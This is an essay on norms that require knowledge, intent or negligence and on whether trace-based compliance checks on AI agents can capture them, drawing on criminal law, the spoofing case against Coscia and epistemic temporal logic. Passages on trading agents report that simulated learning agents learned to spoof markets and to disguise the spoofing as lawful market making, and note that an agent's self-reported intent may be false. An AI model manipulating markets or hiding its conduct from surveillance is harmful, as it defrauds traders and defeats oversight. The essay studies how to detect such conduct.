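# Norms that turn on knowledge, intention or negligence, and what compliance checks on AI agents can capture

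## Mental elements in norms and what a trace-based check looks at

Many legal and moral norms forbid an act only when the person who does it has a certain state of mind. Taking another person's coat is theft if the taker knows it isn't hers and means to keep it, but a mistake if she thinks it is her own. Lawyers call the outward part of an offence, meaning what someone did, in what circumstances and with what result, its *actus reus*. The state of mind or failure of care that the offence also requires is its *mens rea*, or mental element. Engineers have begun to write norms for AI agents, which are software systems that choose and carry out actions with little human supervision. They mostly write these norms as conditions on a record of the situations the agent was in and the things it did. It is not obvious where to look for a mental element in such a record.

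In criminal law, much depends on the mental element. Suppose a van in New Hampshire is travelling at forty miles an hour into a low evening sun, does not brake, and kills a man on a crossing. If the driver had planned for weeks to kill him, this is first-degree murder, which the New Hampshire General Court's *First Degree Murder* defines as purposely causing the death of another (in a few special cases, such as a killing during an armed robbery, "knowingly" is enough). Suppose instead that she had nothing against the man but was late. She saw him despite the glare and drove on, practically certain that the van would kill him, though she would have been glad if he had jumped clear. FindLaw lists knowingly causing death as second-degree murder in the same state, and English lawyers would call this oblique intent.

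Now suppose the van, the street, the speed and the death are the same, but glare hides the man from the driver. If she knows that people use the crossing at that hour and takes the chance, she is acting recklessly. A motorist who kills recklessly can face a manslaughter charge, according to *New Hampshire's Vehicular Homicide and Manslaughter Laws and Penalties*. If she never thinks of pedestrians, though any reasonable driver on that street would have, the charge can drop to negligent homicide.

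### The four levels of culpability

New Hampshire's scheme follows the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show its influence. The Code has three grades of homicide, while New Hampshire has four. Under the Code, a killing is murder if it is purposeful, knowing, or reckless in a way that shows extreme indifference to human life. The maximum sentence for murder is life imprisonment, according to vLex's *Criminal Homicide*. Any other reckless killing is manslaughter, a second-degree felony, and a negligent killing is a third-degree felony, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Reckless or Negligent Involuntary Manslaughter* (2015).

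Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* defines the mental elements. The definitions vary slightly depending on whether they apply to the conduct in an offence, the circumstances around it or its result.

| Level | Conduct | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposely | The actor's conscious object is to act in this way | The actor is aware of them, or believes or hopes that they exist | The actor's conscious object is to cause it |
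| Knowingly | The actor is aware of acting in this way | The actor is aware of them | The actor is aware that it is practically certain to follow |
| Recklessly | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The same, for the risk that they exist | The same, for the risk that it will follow |
| Negligently | The actor should be aware of such a risk | The same | The same |

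For recklessness and negligence, the risk must also be serious enough that taking it, or failing to notice it, is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

The level applies to each element separately. Suppose a statute forbids knowingly selling alcohol to a minor, and a clerk knows she is selling beer but honestly believes the buyer is twenty-five. When a statute names one level without distinguishing among the elements, section 2.02(4) extends that level to all of them, so the clerk must also have known that the buyer was a minor. Her mistake is a defence under section 2.04 because it rules out the knowledge that the offence requires. If a statute names no level, recklessness is the minimum. The extension rule is less tidy in practice, and England traces specific problems in the states' case law to it. Even so, anyone who formalises an offence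 needs to specify a level for every element rather than one for the whole offence.

Section 2.02(5) ranks the levels from highest to lowest: purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently. Proof of a higher level satisfies a requirement of any lower one, so a prosecutor who must prove recklessness can do so by proving purpose. If an offence requires level ℓ for some element, an actor at level *m* meets the requirement exactly when *m* ≥ ℓ.

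This order is stipulated and does not follow from the four definitions. A poor marksman might fire at an enemy from a mile away, hoping to kill him but expecting to miss. If the bullet kills the enemy, the marksman has killed purposely, because the death was his conscious object. He has not met the definition of "knowingly", because he was far from practically certain that the enemy would die. Under Section 2.02(5), his purpose still satisfies a requirement of knowledge. A program that contained the four definitions but not the ordering rule would acquit him of a knowing killing.

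Purpose and knowledge call for a subjective test of what the defendant wanted or believed, while negligence calls for an objective test of what a reasonable person in her place would have noticed. Recklessness combines the two, since the defendant must have been conscious of the risk, and the court then measures her disregard of it against the conduct of a law-abiding person. Negligence also depends partly on the defendant's state of mind. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the court judges a failure to perceive a risk in the light of "the nature and purpose of his conduct and the circumstances known to him", which requires establishing what the defendant knew and was trying to do.

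Strict liability ranks below negligence and requires no mental element for at least one part of the offence. If speeding is such an offence, a driver who speeds because the speedometer reads low still commits it. Section 2.05 of the 1962 Model Penal Code limits strict liability to minor offences called violations, and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* similarly requires one of the four levels of culpability for murder, felonies and misdemeanours, but none for violations.

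People draw similar distinctions in everyday morality. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so a stranger who mistakenly gives a tourist wrong directions has not been dishonest. Someone who makes a promise they don't intend to keep has done wrong as soon as they make it, even before they break it. When someone breaks a promise, most people will want to know whether that person chose to break it or forgot.

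### States, actions and traces

The vocabulary of compliance checking is plainer. A *state* is a description of a situation at one moment, usually a set of facts that hold in it: pedestrians are crossing, the light is red. An *action* is something the agent does in a state, such as stopping or driving on. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run of a system,

*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*ₙ,

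and a *trace-based check* is a test that takes one trace and returns "complies" or "violates". The verdict is a function of the trace and of nothing else. Two runs that leave the same trace therefore get the same verdict, whatever else may differ between them.

An action in this sense covers less than conduct as the *Model Penal Code* defines it. Section 1.13 defines an "act" as a bodily movement, voluntary or involuntary, and "conduct" as an action or omission together with "its accompanying state of mind". Traces contain acts, but even some requirements for the outward side of an offence depend on more than that. A reflex or a movement during sleep is not a voluntary act, and the log entry "drive" does not show whether the driver was awake. Possession counts as an act only if the possessor knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of having it for long enough to get rid of it.

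*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for turning norms of these five kinds (SLEEC for short) into rules that a software tool can verify. A rule consists of a trigger event, a response and usually a deadline. It may also have exceptions, which begin with "unless", and a guard, which is a condition on *measures*, values that the agent can read when it needs them. The paper's running example is a home-care robot for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot's rule R3 begins `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. An exception forbids the robot to call during those four minutes if the measure `humanAssents` is false.

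The verification tool searches a model of the robot for a trace that breaks a rule. It finds one for a design in which the robot finishes its current task before it turns to an emergency. The robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when `HumanOnFloor` occurs. Three ticks of the clock pass, the robot abandons the errand, two more ticks pass, the user assents, and the robot calls for help. Five ticks are more than R3 allows, so the trace violates it. Calinescu and colleagues say the engineers of this design "inadvertently" gave the errand priority. "Inadvertently" is a mental term close to negligence, but it describes the engineers and appears in neither the rule nor the trace.

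The rules' `humanAssents` and `userOccupied` are close to mental terms, but they describe the user rather than the robot. `userOccupied` is true when the user is busy with something the robot should not interrupt. A check of the whole rule set showed that R3 would stop the robot from calling help for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. The repair added a similar measure, `userResponsive`, which the robot can establish by asking the user a question and watching for a reply. Calinescu and colleagues deliberately leave the robot's own knowledge unspecified. They note that an agent may keep track of its surroundings in many ways, and that the rules do not require any particular one.

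In the implementation described, `HumanOnFloor` is an event that comes from the robot's fall detection. If the camera misses a fall, the event never occurs, R3 never applies and the trace complies, even if the camera was badly placed. R3 therefore in effect covers only the falls that the robot has detected, which gives it a crude, unstated knowledge requirement. A norm against *failing* to notice falls would need an independent record that a fall took place.

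Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, study a case closer to the van. They write policies for a simulated self-driving agent and attach penalties to them. Their sixth rule, `obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)`, requires the agent to stop wherever pedestrians are crossing. They assess compliance for each event, which is a pair ⟨σ, *a*⟩ of a state and what the agent does in it. An event complies with the obligations of a policy if it includes every action obligatory in σ and no action from which the agent must abstain. The agent gets three penalty points for each time step in which it breaks the pedestrian rule, and the program adds up the points over the whole plan.

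All four versions of the van driver would get the same three points for failing to stop. Tummala and Inclezan do grade speeding, but only by how far the agent exceeds the limit. On slower roads, the agent loses one point for going more than five but less than ten miles an hour over, two points for ten to nineteen, and three for twenty or more. For harm to pedestrians, they suggest a far higher penalty, such as fifty points, and a constraint that excludes any plan that would incur it. This makes the norm stricter, but every violation of it still gets the same penalty.

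The conditions in these policies are facts about streets, signs and traffic, even though the agent's violations are all, in a sense, deliberate. The framework is designed to let an agent with an urgent goal choose a plan that breaks rules after comparing the penalties. In one emergency plan, the agent drives at 85 miles an hour where the limit is 25, stops for pedestrians at the end of that stretch, and then drives at 45 where the limit is 15. The planning program has computed each violation before the agent moves. In a prosecution, this would be strong evidence of intent, but a penalty statement in this language cannot express it.

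Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, offers a definition that does not depend on any one set of rules. Write O(*p* | *q*) for an obligation that *p* hold if *q* does, and KB for the knowledge base, the store of facts and rules from which the system draws its conclusions. An agent violates the obligation when

KB ⊨ *q* and KB ⊭ *p*,

that is, when the condition follows from the knowledge base and the content does not. If *q* is "pedestrians are crossing" and *p* is "the van stops", the van violates the obligation when the first statement follows and the second does not. An agent violates a prohibition of *p* when *p* does follow.

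Although this definition uses the word "knowledge", it has only one store for everything, so it cannot express "knowingly failing to stop". That requires both the fact that someone is on the crossing and the separate fact that the driver is aware of it. Alcaraz takes a state to represent the environment as the agent perceives it, so one could read the store as a rough picture of what the agent knows. On that reading, the definition has no separate place for the facts themselves and cannot express that the agent was mistaken or should have looked harder.

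The same holds when the definition is used in training. Alcaraz builds on an agent by Neufeld that uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Every state carries labels. "Constitutive" norms turn these labels into social or legal facts, and the system counts a violation wherever the labels clash with an obligation or prohibition in force. For each action, the agent learns to estimate future reward and future violations. It discards actions whose expected violations exceed a threshold, unless that would leave none, and takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. The labels alone determine the violation count. In the thesis's example of a constitutive norm, taking an item and leaving the shop without paying counts as stealing unless the person is the manager. Under this rule, a shopper who has forgotten the jar in her coat pocket is stealing,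 although the law of theft ordinarily requires an intention to deprive the owner.

Alcaraz describes Pinocchio as an agent with goals and beliefs, and asks whether agents that learn purely from data or experience can deliberately violate a norm. He thinks a solid answer is unrealistic because such systems are too opaque. The definition of a violation, however, does not refer to goals, beliefs or intent.

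The rule languages have terms for the user's assent and the car's speed, but none for the agent's own knowledge, purpose or carelessness. They treat every norm as one of strict liability with exceptions, which American criminal codes mostly reserve for minor offences. This is adequate for many norms. Checking whether a robot called for help within four minutes doesn't require knowing its motives. Other norms that will apply to AI agents depend on the agent's mental state, such as the ban on spoofing, which is placing market orders that the trader intends to cancel. SLEEC's syntax would allow a designer to add a measure `agentKnows` and use it in a guard, but she would then have to specify which states and actions make it true.

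A *run* is everything that happens inside and outside the agent during one operation of the system, and trace(*r*) is the recorded sequence of states and actions from run *r*. Does every norm *N* with a mental element have a trace-based check *C* such that, for every run *r*, *C*(trace(*r*)) = "violates" exactly when *r* violates *N*?

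## Why the same record can show a lawful act or an offence

For some norms, no such check exists. The argument has three premises.

1. Some norms give different verdicts on two agents who differ only in their mental states.
2. Two such agents can produce the same trace.
3. A trace-based check gives one verdict per trace.

Suppose that run *r*₁ violates *N*, run *r*₂ does not, and trace(*r*₁) = trace(*r*₂). Every check *C* then returns the same verdict for both runs, so it is wrong about *r*₂ if it returns "violates" and wrong about *r*₁ if it returns "complies". A single such pair therefore rules out a correct check. If no such pair exists, a correct check exists in principle. It returns, for each trace, the verdict that is correct under *N* for every run that leaves that trace.

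The third premise is true by definition, so anyone who resists the conclusion must reject the first or the second.

### Offences that conduct alone does not identify

The ban on spoofing supports the first premise. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), an opinion of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, illustrates the practice with a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. He places a small order to buy at $3.00. He also offers large quantities for sale at $3.04, then $3.03 and so on, until corn seems so plentiful that the price drops and his small order is filled. Within milliseconds he cancels the large orders, which he never meant to fill.

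Traders may lawfully place large orders and cancel them. The Dodd-Frank Act, which made spoofing a crime in the United States in 2010, therefore defines it by the trader's intent, as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel" the order before it is executed. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published guidance interpreting these words as requiring intent "beyond recklessness", so even a reckless trader is not spoofing. Nor is a trader who cancels an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. But if a trader places a single order intending to cancel it before execution, that order can be an offence, even if it was partly filled.

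The same section of the statute also forbids buying a contract above the lowest offer available on that exchange, or selling below the highest bid. Several firms asked the CFTC to read an intent to disrupt the market into this ban as well, but it declined because Congress had put no such requirement there. A program can test for this offence by comparing each trade with the order book at that moment, without any information about the trader. A third ban falls between these two. It covers disorderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange sets its settlement price, and requires at least recklessness.

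Under the English law of attempts, outwardly harmless conduct can be an offence. *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (House of Lords, 1986) concerned a man who agreed to receive a suitcase of drugs and distribute the contents. He was arrested outside Southall station, where he had gone to deliver a package of powder. He believed the powder was heroin or cannabis, and made what amounted to a full confession. Analysis showed that it was snuff or something similar, but the Lords upheld his convictions for attempted drug offences. If he had thought the powder was snuff, the same delivery would have been lawful.

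The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to an offence and an intent to commit that offence. In *Anderton v Ryan*, the House of Lords distinguished "objectively innocent" acts from others. A woman had bought a cheap video recorder that she believed was stolen, and the court assumed that it was not. A trace-based check could apply an exemption for objectively innocent acts, because the exemption ignores what the person believed. The Lords abandoned it a year later in *Shivpuri*, where Lord Hailsham remarked that the draftsman had defined the prohibited act by reference to an intent, while criminal statutes usually define the act separately.

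Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, fraud by false representation requires a false statement, but also dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading, and an intention to make a gain or expose someone else to a loss. Two sellers might use the same words to tell their customers that a car has had one owner when it has had three. Both statements are untrue, but a seller who honestly relied on a forged logbook has not committed fraud.

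Chan and Simester (2011), in *Four functions of mens rea*, write that the actus reus of some offences "does not specify a wrong", so the act is wrong only if the mental element is present. When someone breaks another person's arm, the harm is visible whatever he was thinking, and the mental element helps to settle whether he was at fault. Picking up a glass of beer from a bar is the actus reus of theft, but it is not wrong without the mental element. Buying fertiliser is lawful unless the buyer intends to make a bomb with it. A shopkeeper who cuts her prices may know that she will ruin a competitor, but on their account she wrongs him only if she cuts them in order to ruin him. They place most economic wrongs in this class, because people in a market constantly damage each other's interests by legitimate means.

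Hal Ashton uses the term "why-crimes" for offences where the conduct is lawful unless someone does it with a certain purpose. Ashton argues in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) that these offences give the owner of an algorithm an extra layer of protection. A prosecutor would have to show that the algorithm had the necessary mental state, and until then it would be unclear whether an offence had taken place at all.

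A trace-based check causes more problems with spoofing than it did with the van in New Hampshire. A check that flags every death on a crossing cannot distinguish murder from negligent homicide, but nobody wants any of those deaths. An engineer can therefore program the van not to hit people and leave the courts to grade any offence. A similar rule would not work for spoofing, because programming a trading agent never to cancel an order would also prevent a great deal of ordinary trading.

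### Two agents with one log

The second premise requires two agents that differ in intent but leave the same log. Suppose two trading agents each trade a futures contract for an hour, and each log shows the same 100 orders. Four are orders to buy five contracts each, and all four are filled. The other 96 are offers to sell fifty contracts each, and the agent cancels every one, usually within a second.

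The quoting agent is a market maker, which profits by standing ready both to buy and to sell. It holds more contracts than its owner wants, so it offers many for sale and bids for few. Several times a second it re-estimates what a contract is worth. When the estimate changes, it withdraws its offers, because a stale quote lets better-informed traders profit at its expense. If a buyer had accepted an offer before it was withdrawn, the owner would have been pleased with the sale.

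The decoy agent is trying to buy twenty contracts cheaply. It places the large offers to make it look as if there are many sellers. It cancels them when a small order has traded, one second has passed, or a buyer comes close to accepting.

During this hour, the quoting agent's estimates happen to move at exactly the moments when the decoy agent would cancel for its own reasons, and no buyer comes near the large offers. The two logs are then identical down to the timestamps. This is an unlikely coincidence, though less so if the timestamps are coarse, and the argument needs only that it is possible. (Anyone who doubts that software can have intentions can put a human trader in place of each agent. The logs stay the same.)

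Under the Dodd-Frank definition, the decoy agent has placed 96 forbidden orders and the quoting agent none. Returning "violates" for this log would therefore prohibit a lawful way of trading, while returning "complies" would allow the decoy agent to keep placing forbidden orders.

The high proportion of cancelled orders does not show whether an offence took place. Michael Coscia, the defendant in the case that Ripple decided, claimed that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. If he was roughly right, 96 cancellations in 100 are ordinary. The figure also shows why expecting to cancel an order cannot be the same as intending to cancel it. The quoting agent's owner may know that nearly all of its offers will be withdrawn before anyone accepts them. If that knowledge were enough for spoofing, most market makers would be guilty of it.

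If a buyer had approached, the decoy agent would have withdrawn its offers and the quoting agent would have sold. No buyer approached, so this difference does not appear in either log. Tests of an agent's aims often depend on what it would have done in other circumstances, which is one reason a single trace is not enough for them.

### Adding the mental state to the record

One could reply that the log records too little. A designer could add a fact called `intendsToCancel` to the trading log, as she could add `agentKnows` to the home-care robot's rules, and record its value each time the agent places an order. A rule against placing an order while `intendsToCancel` is true would be an ordinary trace-based rule, and it would give the right verdict on both agents if the recorded values were correct.

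This reply is correct but limited, and it applies to any norm. If the record contains everything on which a norm depends, two runs with the same record always warrant the same verdict. Whether a check on traces can enforce a norm therefore depends on both the norm and the vocabulary used to describe the states. The argument from identical traces holds only relative to a given vocabulary.

A program might calculate the value of `intendsToCancel` from the orders and cancellations already in the log, for example by setting it to "true" once the agent has cancelled more than 95 per cent of its large orders. But the quoting agent and the decoy agent have the same log, so they would get the same value. In general, if a new variable *m* is a function of the old trace, then runs with equal traces have equal values of *m*, so adding *m* does not help distinguish them.

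The agent could instead report its own intention, but the report may be false, and an agent that spoofed while reporting honest intentions would pass the check. The remaining option is to read the intention from the agent's internal workings, which is harder for some agents than for others. A designer could log the plan that Tummala and Inclezan's self-driving agent computes in advance, and an auditor can read the cancellation rules in a hand-written trading program. But a trained neural network has no component that its designers labelled as an intention, and finding an intention in it, if there is one, is itself a research problem.

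A nurse can check the home-care robot's `HumanOnFloor` by walking into the room and looking, but there is no equally simple way to check whether `intendsToCancel` has the right value. Spoofing also requires that the trader intend to cancel the order when she places it, so a trader who changes her mind two seconds later is innocent. If the log recorded the intention only at the moment of cancellation, the quoting agent and the decoy agent would both look guilty.

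The richer state description therefore makes it possible to express the norm, but the state it describes still has to be observed. That is some progress, since a designer at least knows what she would need to measure, though she still needs a way to measure it.

### Longer records

A year's record might seem enough to distinguish the two agents, even if they could leave the same trace for an hour. Buyers will eventually come close to the large offers, and the decoy agent will withdraw them every time. Suppose the quoting agent would withdraw in half of these cases, because its estimate happened to move. The probability that it would do so ten times in a row is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. For thirty times in a row, the probability is less than one in a billion, so an investigator who saw thirty straight withdrawals could be confident that the agent was a decoy.

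The arithmetic depends on her knowing how a lawful trader would behave. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) lists this among the obstacles to detection, because the legal definition is loose and it is unclear how spoofing differs quantitatively from other strategies. A lawful trader, like a spoofer, might withdraw offers whenever buyers approach, because sudden interest could mean the buyers know something the trader doesn't. An agent that learns may also come to resemble lawful traders more closely. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which an order-generating model learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as legitimate market making.

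In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how surveillance rules perform in a simulated market. The rules raise an alert when an account's orders match certain patterns, which the researchers say "do not estimate intent". In 1,680 sessions, they gave lawful trading tasks to two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every alert occurred because an agent's new order matched one of its own older orders, so that it traded with itself. None came from the patterns of large cancelled orders that the rules also cover. Nandi and colleagues conclude that zero alerts do not establish an agent's compliance.

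They also trained a detector on order schedules that an automated search had produced to profit from moving the price. It caught all 2,400 test episodes, but it also flagged 15 per cent of the sessions of a large market maker that they had programmed to trade legitimately. Suppose that one session in a hundred is manipulative and that all the others resemble this market maker's. Out of a thousand sessions, the detector would then flag ten correctly and about 150 wrongly. These are simulated results for one kind of trader, and a better detector may well make fewer errors. Even this one could help a compliance officer decide where to look, but it could not serve as the definition of an offence.

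Long records are also unavailable when a check would be most useful. The CFTC does not require a pattern of activity for spoofing, so an agent's first order can violate the ban. A check used to screen that order before it enters the market has no history of cancellations to draw on.

### How a court found intent

A jury can convict someone of a crime that requires intent by inferring the intent from what the person did. Perhaps a program could likewise infer an AI agent's intent from a record of its actions.

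Coscia's conviction is an example of such an inference. For about ten weeks from August 2011, he traded futures with two programs he had commissioned, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. They placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other, cancelled the large orders once the small one had traded, then repeated this with the sides reversed. A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. On appeal, the only issue on the spoofing evidence was whether he had intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them, because his trading history showed that he had cancelled the vast majority of them.

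Some of the evidence came from order records. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, against 65 per cent for other high-frequency traders. His average order was about sixteen times as large as his average trade, while the ratio for other traders ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

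Other evidence came from what people said. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had wanted something that would act like a "decoy" and "pump" the market. Park explained that the programs cancelled the large orders once a set time had passed (usually measured in milliseconds), a large order had partly traded, or the small orders had fully traded. When investigators had earlier asked Coscia why the program protected only the large orders in this way, he answered that this was "just how it was programmed".

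Ripple wrote that no single piece of this evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, but a rational jury could find the intent from all of it together. Even the statistical evidence went beyond a check on a single trace, because several of the figures compare Coscia with other traders and so depend on a whole set of traces. The jury then interpreted those figures in light of what Park had said the programs were for.

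A very low fill rate makes it more probable that a trader intended to cancel, but it does not define that intent. If a fill rate below 0.1 per cent did define it, a trader whose large orders failed to trade for some innocent reason would be guilty whatever her explanation, and a spoofer who was slow to cancel and had many of his decoys filled would be innocent. The law accepts neither result. At trial, Coscia could argue that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded against them, and the jury could disbelieve him. His argument was relevant because the offence depended on his intent and not on the numbers alone.

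Cancellation rules distinguish spoofing from lawful trading only when one also knows what the orders were for, which complicates the court's account of intent. Ripple writes that a lawful trader cancels only if some later condition arises, as with a "fill-or-kill" order, which is withdrawn if it cannot trade in full immediately, whereas Coscia intended from the start always to cancel his large orders. But the passing of half a second is also a later condition, and a market maker might cancel her orders after half a second to keep her quotes from going stale. Ripple does address purpose, adding that Coscia meant to use the large orders to shift the market and not to trade on them. The programs' code was strong evidence of that purpose, but a trader with a different purpose could have used the same code.

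A prosecutor would lack much of the evidence that convicted Coscia if the trader were an agent that had learned its own strategy. *The Agentic Regulator* reports that a learning agent in another market simulation, whose only task was to maximise profit, could discover and use spoofing if it could place and cancel orders. The prosecutor of such a case would still have the fill rates, but no witness like Park could explain what the cancellations were for, because nobody would have asked for a decoy. David Byrd suggests in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) that inadvertent spoofing by such an agent may not currently be a violation, because the CFTC excludes reckless trading from the offence. He proposes codifying best practices for avoiding inadvertent spoofing.

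## Knowledge: why it depends on more than one run

A designer who adds the measure `agentKnows` to a robot's rules has to specify when it is true. She could use a definition that computer scientists developed long ago for distributed systems, in which several machines work together and each has only part of the information.

The definition starts from an agent's *local state*, which is all the information it holds at a given moment. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) offers the rule of thumb that a local state should contain whatever local information the agent may use when it decides what to do. Let *R* be the set of all runs that could occur, and let a *point* (*r*, *m*) be the moment *m* in run *r*. In *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, as in most of this literature, an agent knows a fact *p* at a point if *p* is true at every point where the agent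 has the same local state:

K*p* holds at (*r*, *m*) exactly when *p* holds at every point (*r*′, *m*′) of *R* with local(*r*′, *m*′) = local(*r*, *m*).

The agent cannot tell these points apart, so if *p* is true at all of them, its information rules out *p* being false. The actual point is one of them, so an agent can know only truths. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) calls a local state that meets this condition "ample evidence" for *p*. The definition doesn't require a mind, so a thermostat whose sensor never fails counts as knowing when the room is cold. The definition is still in use, for example in *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (2025), which concerns networks where some machines may crash.

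### A robot that gives penicillin

Suppose a care robot reads a patient's record when it enters the room and then gives the patient penicillin. The record either shows a penicillin allergy or leaves the allergy field blank, and the robot has no other source of information. Three runs are possible.

| Run | Patient | Record | Action | Does the robot know of an allergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allergic | Shows the allergy | Gives penicillin | Yes |
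| 2 | Allergic | Blank | Gives penicillin | No |
| 3 | Not allergic | Blank | Gives penicillin | No, as there is none |

In run 1 the robot has read of the allergy. The patient is allergic in run 1, and no other run has that local state, so the robot knows of the allergy. In run 2 the robot has read a blank record. It has the same local state in run 3, where the patient has no allergy, so in run 2 it does not know of the allergy. Only run 1 violates a norm against knowingly giving penicillin to an allergic patient.

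Now suppose the hospital moves the robot to a ward that admits only patients with a penicillin allergy. Run 3 can no longer occur, which leaves runs 1 and 2. A blank record now always belongs to an allergic patient, so by the definition the robot knows of the allergy in run 2, and run 2 violates the norm. But the patient, record, injection and trace in run 2 are the same as before the move. Even a complete copy of the robot's memory would be the same, whereas the two trading agents with identical logs differed internally.

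It may seem wrong to say that the robot gained knowledge just by being moved to the allergy ward. A nurse there knows that her patients are allergic because she knows which ward she is on, and the robot may not have that information. The definition can accommodate this objection, but only if the designer changes the set of runs *R* to include runs from both wards. Run 3 is then possible again, so the robot does not know that its patient is allergic.

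The verdict also depends on what the agent can observe. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) model two versions of a hiring process that have the same set of traces. In both, a woman applies for a job in IT while the recruiter wants a woman for a job in sales, and she gets no offer. In one version she sees the recruiter's preferences afterwards, so she knows why she failed, while in the other she doesn't see them and knows only that she should have done something differently.

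### Hyperproperties

A *trace property* is a set of traces, and a system has the property if each of its traces is in that set. The rules for the home-care robot and the self-driving car are trace properties. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term *hyperproperty* in 2008 for a set of trace properties. A system has a hyperproperty if the set of all its traces is one of those trace properties. The idea comes from computer security. A program leaks a password if its visible output would have been different with a different password, and a single run cannot show that.

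The penicillin norm is a hyperproperty, not a trace property. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, so a system that satisfies one will still satisfy it after some of the system's runs are removed. Suppose the designer has reprogrammed the robot to withhold penicillin whenever it reads of an allergy, so that run 1 is now harmless. The robot complies with the norm in every run as long as run 3 is possible, but if run 3 is removed, it violates the norm in run 2. The norm therefore can't be equivalent to any set of individually acceptable traces. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) makes the general point that logics of knowledge define hyperproperties, because they evaluate a statement by relating several possible courses of events.

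Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a standard language for trace properties, with operators such as □ for "always". *Epistemic temporal logic* adds the knowledge operator K. The norm then reads

□ ¬(*give* ∧ K *allergic*),

which means that at no time does the robot give penicillin while it knows that the patient is allergic.

*Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014) studies a version of this logic with "perfect recall", in which an agent remembers everything it has observed and can count the time steps. Under this assumption, a shopper who absent-mindedly put a jar in her coat pocket would still know it was there when she left the shop. If forgetting is to count as an excuse, the designer has to use the agent's actual local states, which need not contain its earlier ones.

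Other languages compare runs explicitly, with formulas that begin "for every run there is another run such that". Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced one, HyperLTL, in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) and claimed that it could express everything in a common epistemic temporal logic. Bozzelli and colleagues proved that neither HyperLTL nor the more powerful HyperCTL* can do so, although they note that the claim holds under a more generous reading of the quantifiers that Clarkson and colleagues also considered.

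If a robot gives a patient a dose every day, showing that it did not know of the patient's allergy on Monday requires a run that looks the same to the robot up to Monday but in which the patient has no allergy. Thursday's dose may need a different run. A HyperLTL formula has to choose a fixed number of comparison runs before the first day, but the number of doses may have no limit. According to *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023), adding operators that refer to the past can remedy this, as can quantification over propositions, which is available in HyperQPTL, the language that *Realizing Omega-regular Hyperproperties* (2021) examines. So a tool that checks hyperproperties does not necessarily handle knowledge.

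### Turning the definition into a monitor

Someone who builds compliance checks could reply that this dependence doesn't matter once the system *R* is given, because, as *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* notes, the local state alone then determines what an agent knows. A programmer can work out in advance, for each local state, whether the patient is allergic at every point that shares it. For the three original runs, this gives a table with two rows: the robot knows about the allergy if the record shows it, and doesn't know if the record is blank. A monitor can then read the robot's local state from the log, look up the matching row, and check whether the robot gave penicillin.

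This trace-based check gives the correct verdict on every run in *R*. It is consistent with the argument from identical traces, because when *R* is fixed and the log contains the local states, runs with the same trace always have the same verdict.

The table is correct only for the set of runs the programmer used. When the robot moves to the allergy ward, the entry for a blank record has to change from "does not know" to "knows", even though the log looks the same. Whoever runs the monitor therefore needs a model of the system as well as a log, and has to rebuild the table after any relevant change in the robot's surroundings.

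More logs cannot replace the model. A single log of run 3 shows that a robot seeing a blank record does not know that the patient is allergic. But no number of logs like run 2 can show that it does know, because the next patient with a blank record might not be allergic. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) prove a related result in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, that for a large class of requirements of the form "for every run there is another run such that", no finite set of observed runs can settle whether a system meets them. A ban on knowingly doing something has much the same form, since for every run in which the robot gives penicillin to an allergic patient, there must be another that looks the same to the robot but in which the patient is not allergic.

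Stucki and colleagues propose "gray-box" monitoring, which combines the observed runs with a model of what the system can do. They tried it on a privacy rule that allows a program to collect only the data it uses. Their monitor can return "inconclusive" as well as "yes" or "no", because the model may be approximate and some questions about it may be too hard to compute.

The possible runs of a robot that reads one field of a form are easy to list. For an agent that reads free text in a busy hospital, someone has to decide which situations count as possible, and that decision can change the verdict. If the robot were on trial, the prosecution would want to exclude the runs in which patients with blank records are healthy, which the defence would want to include.

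### Norms that apply only to those who know

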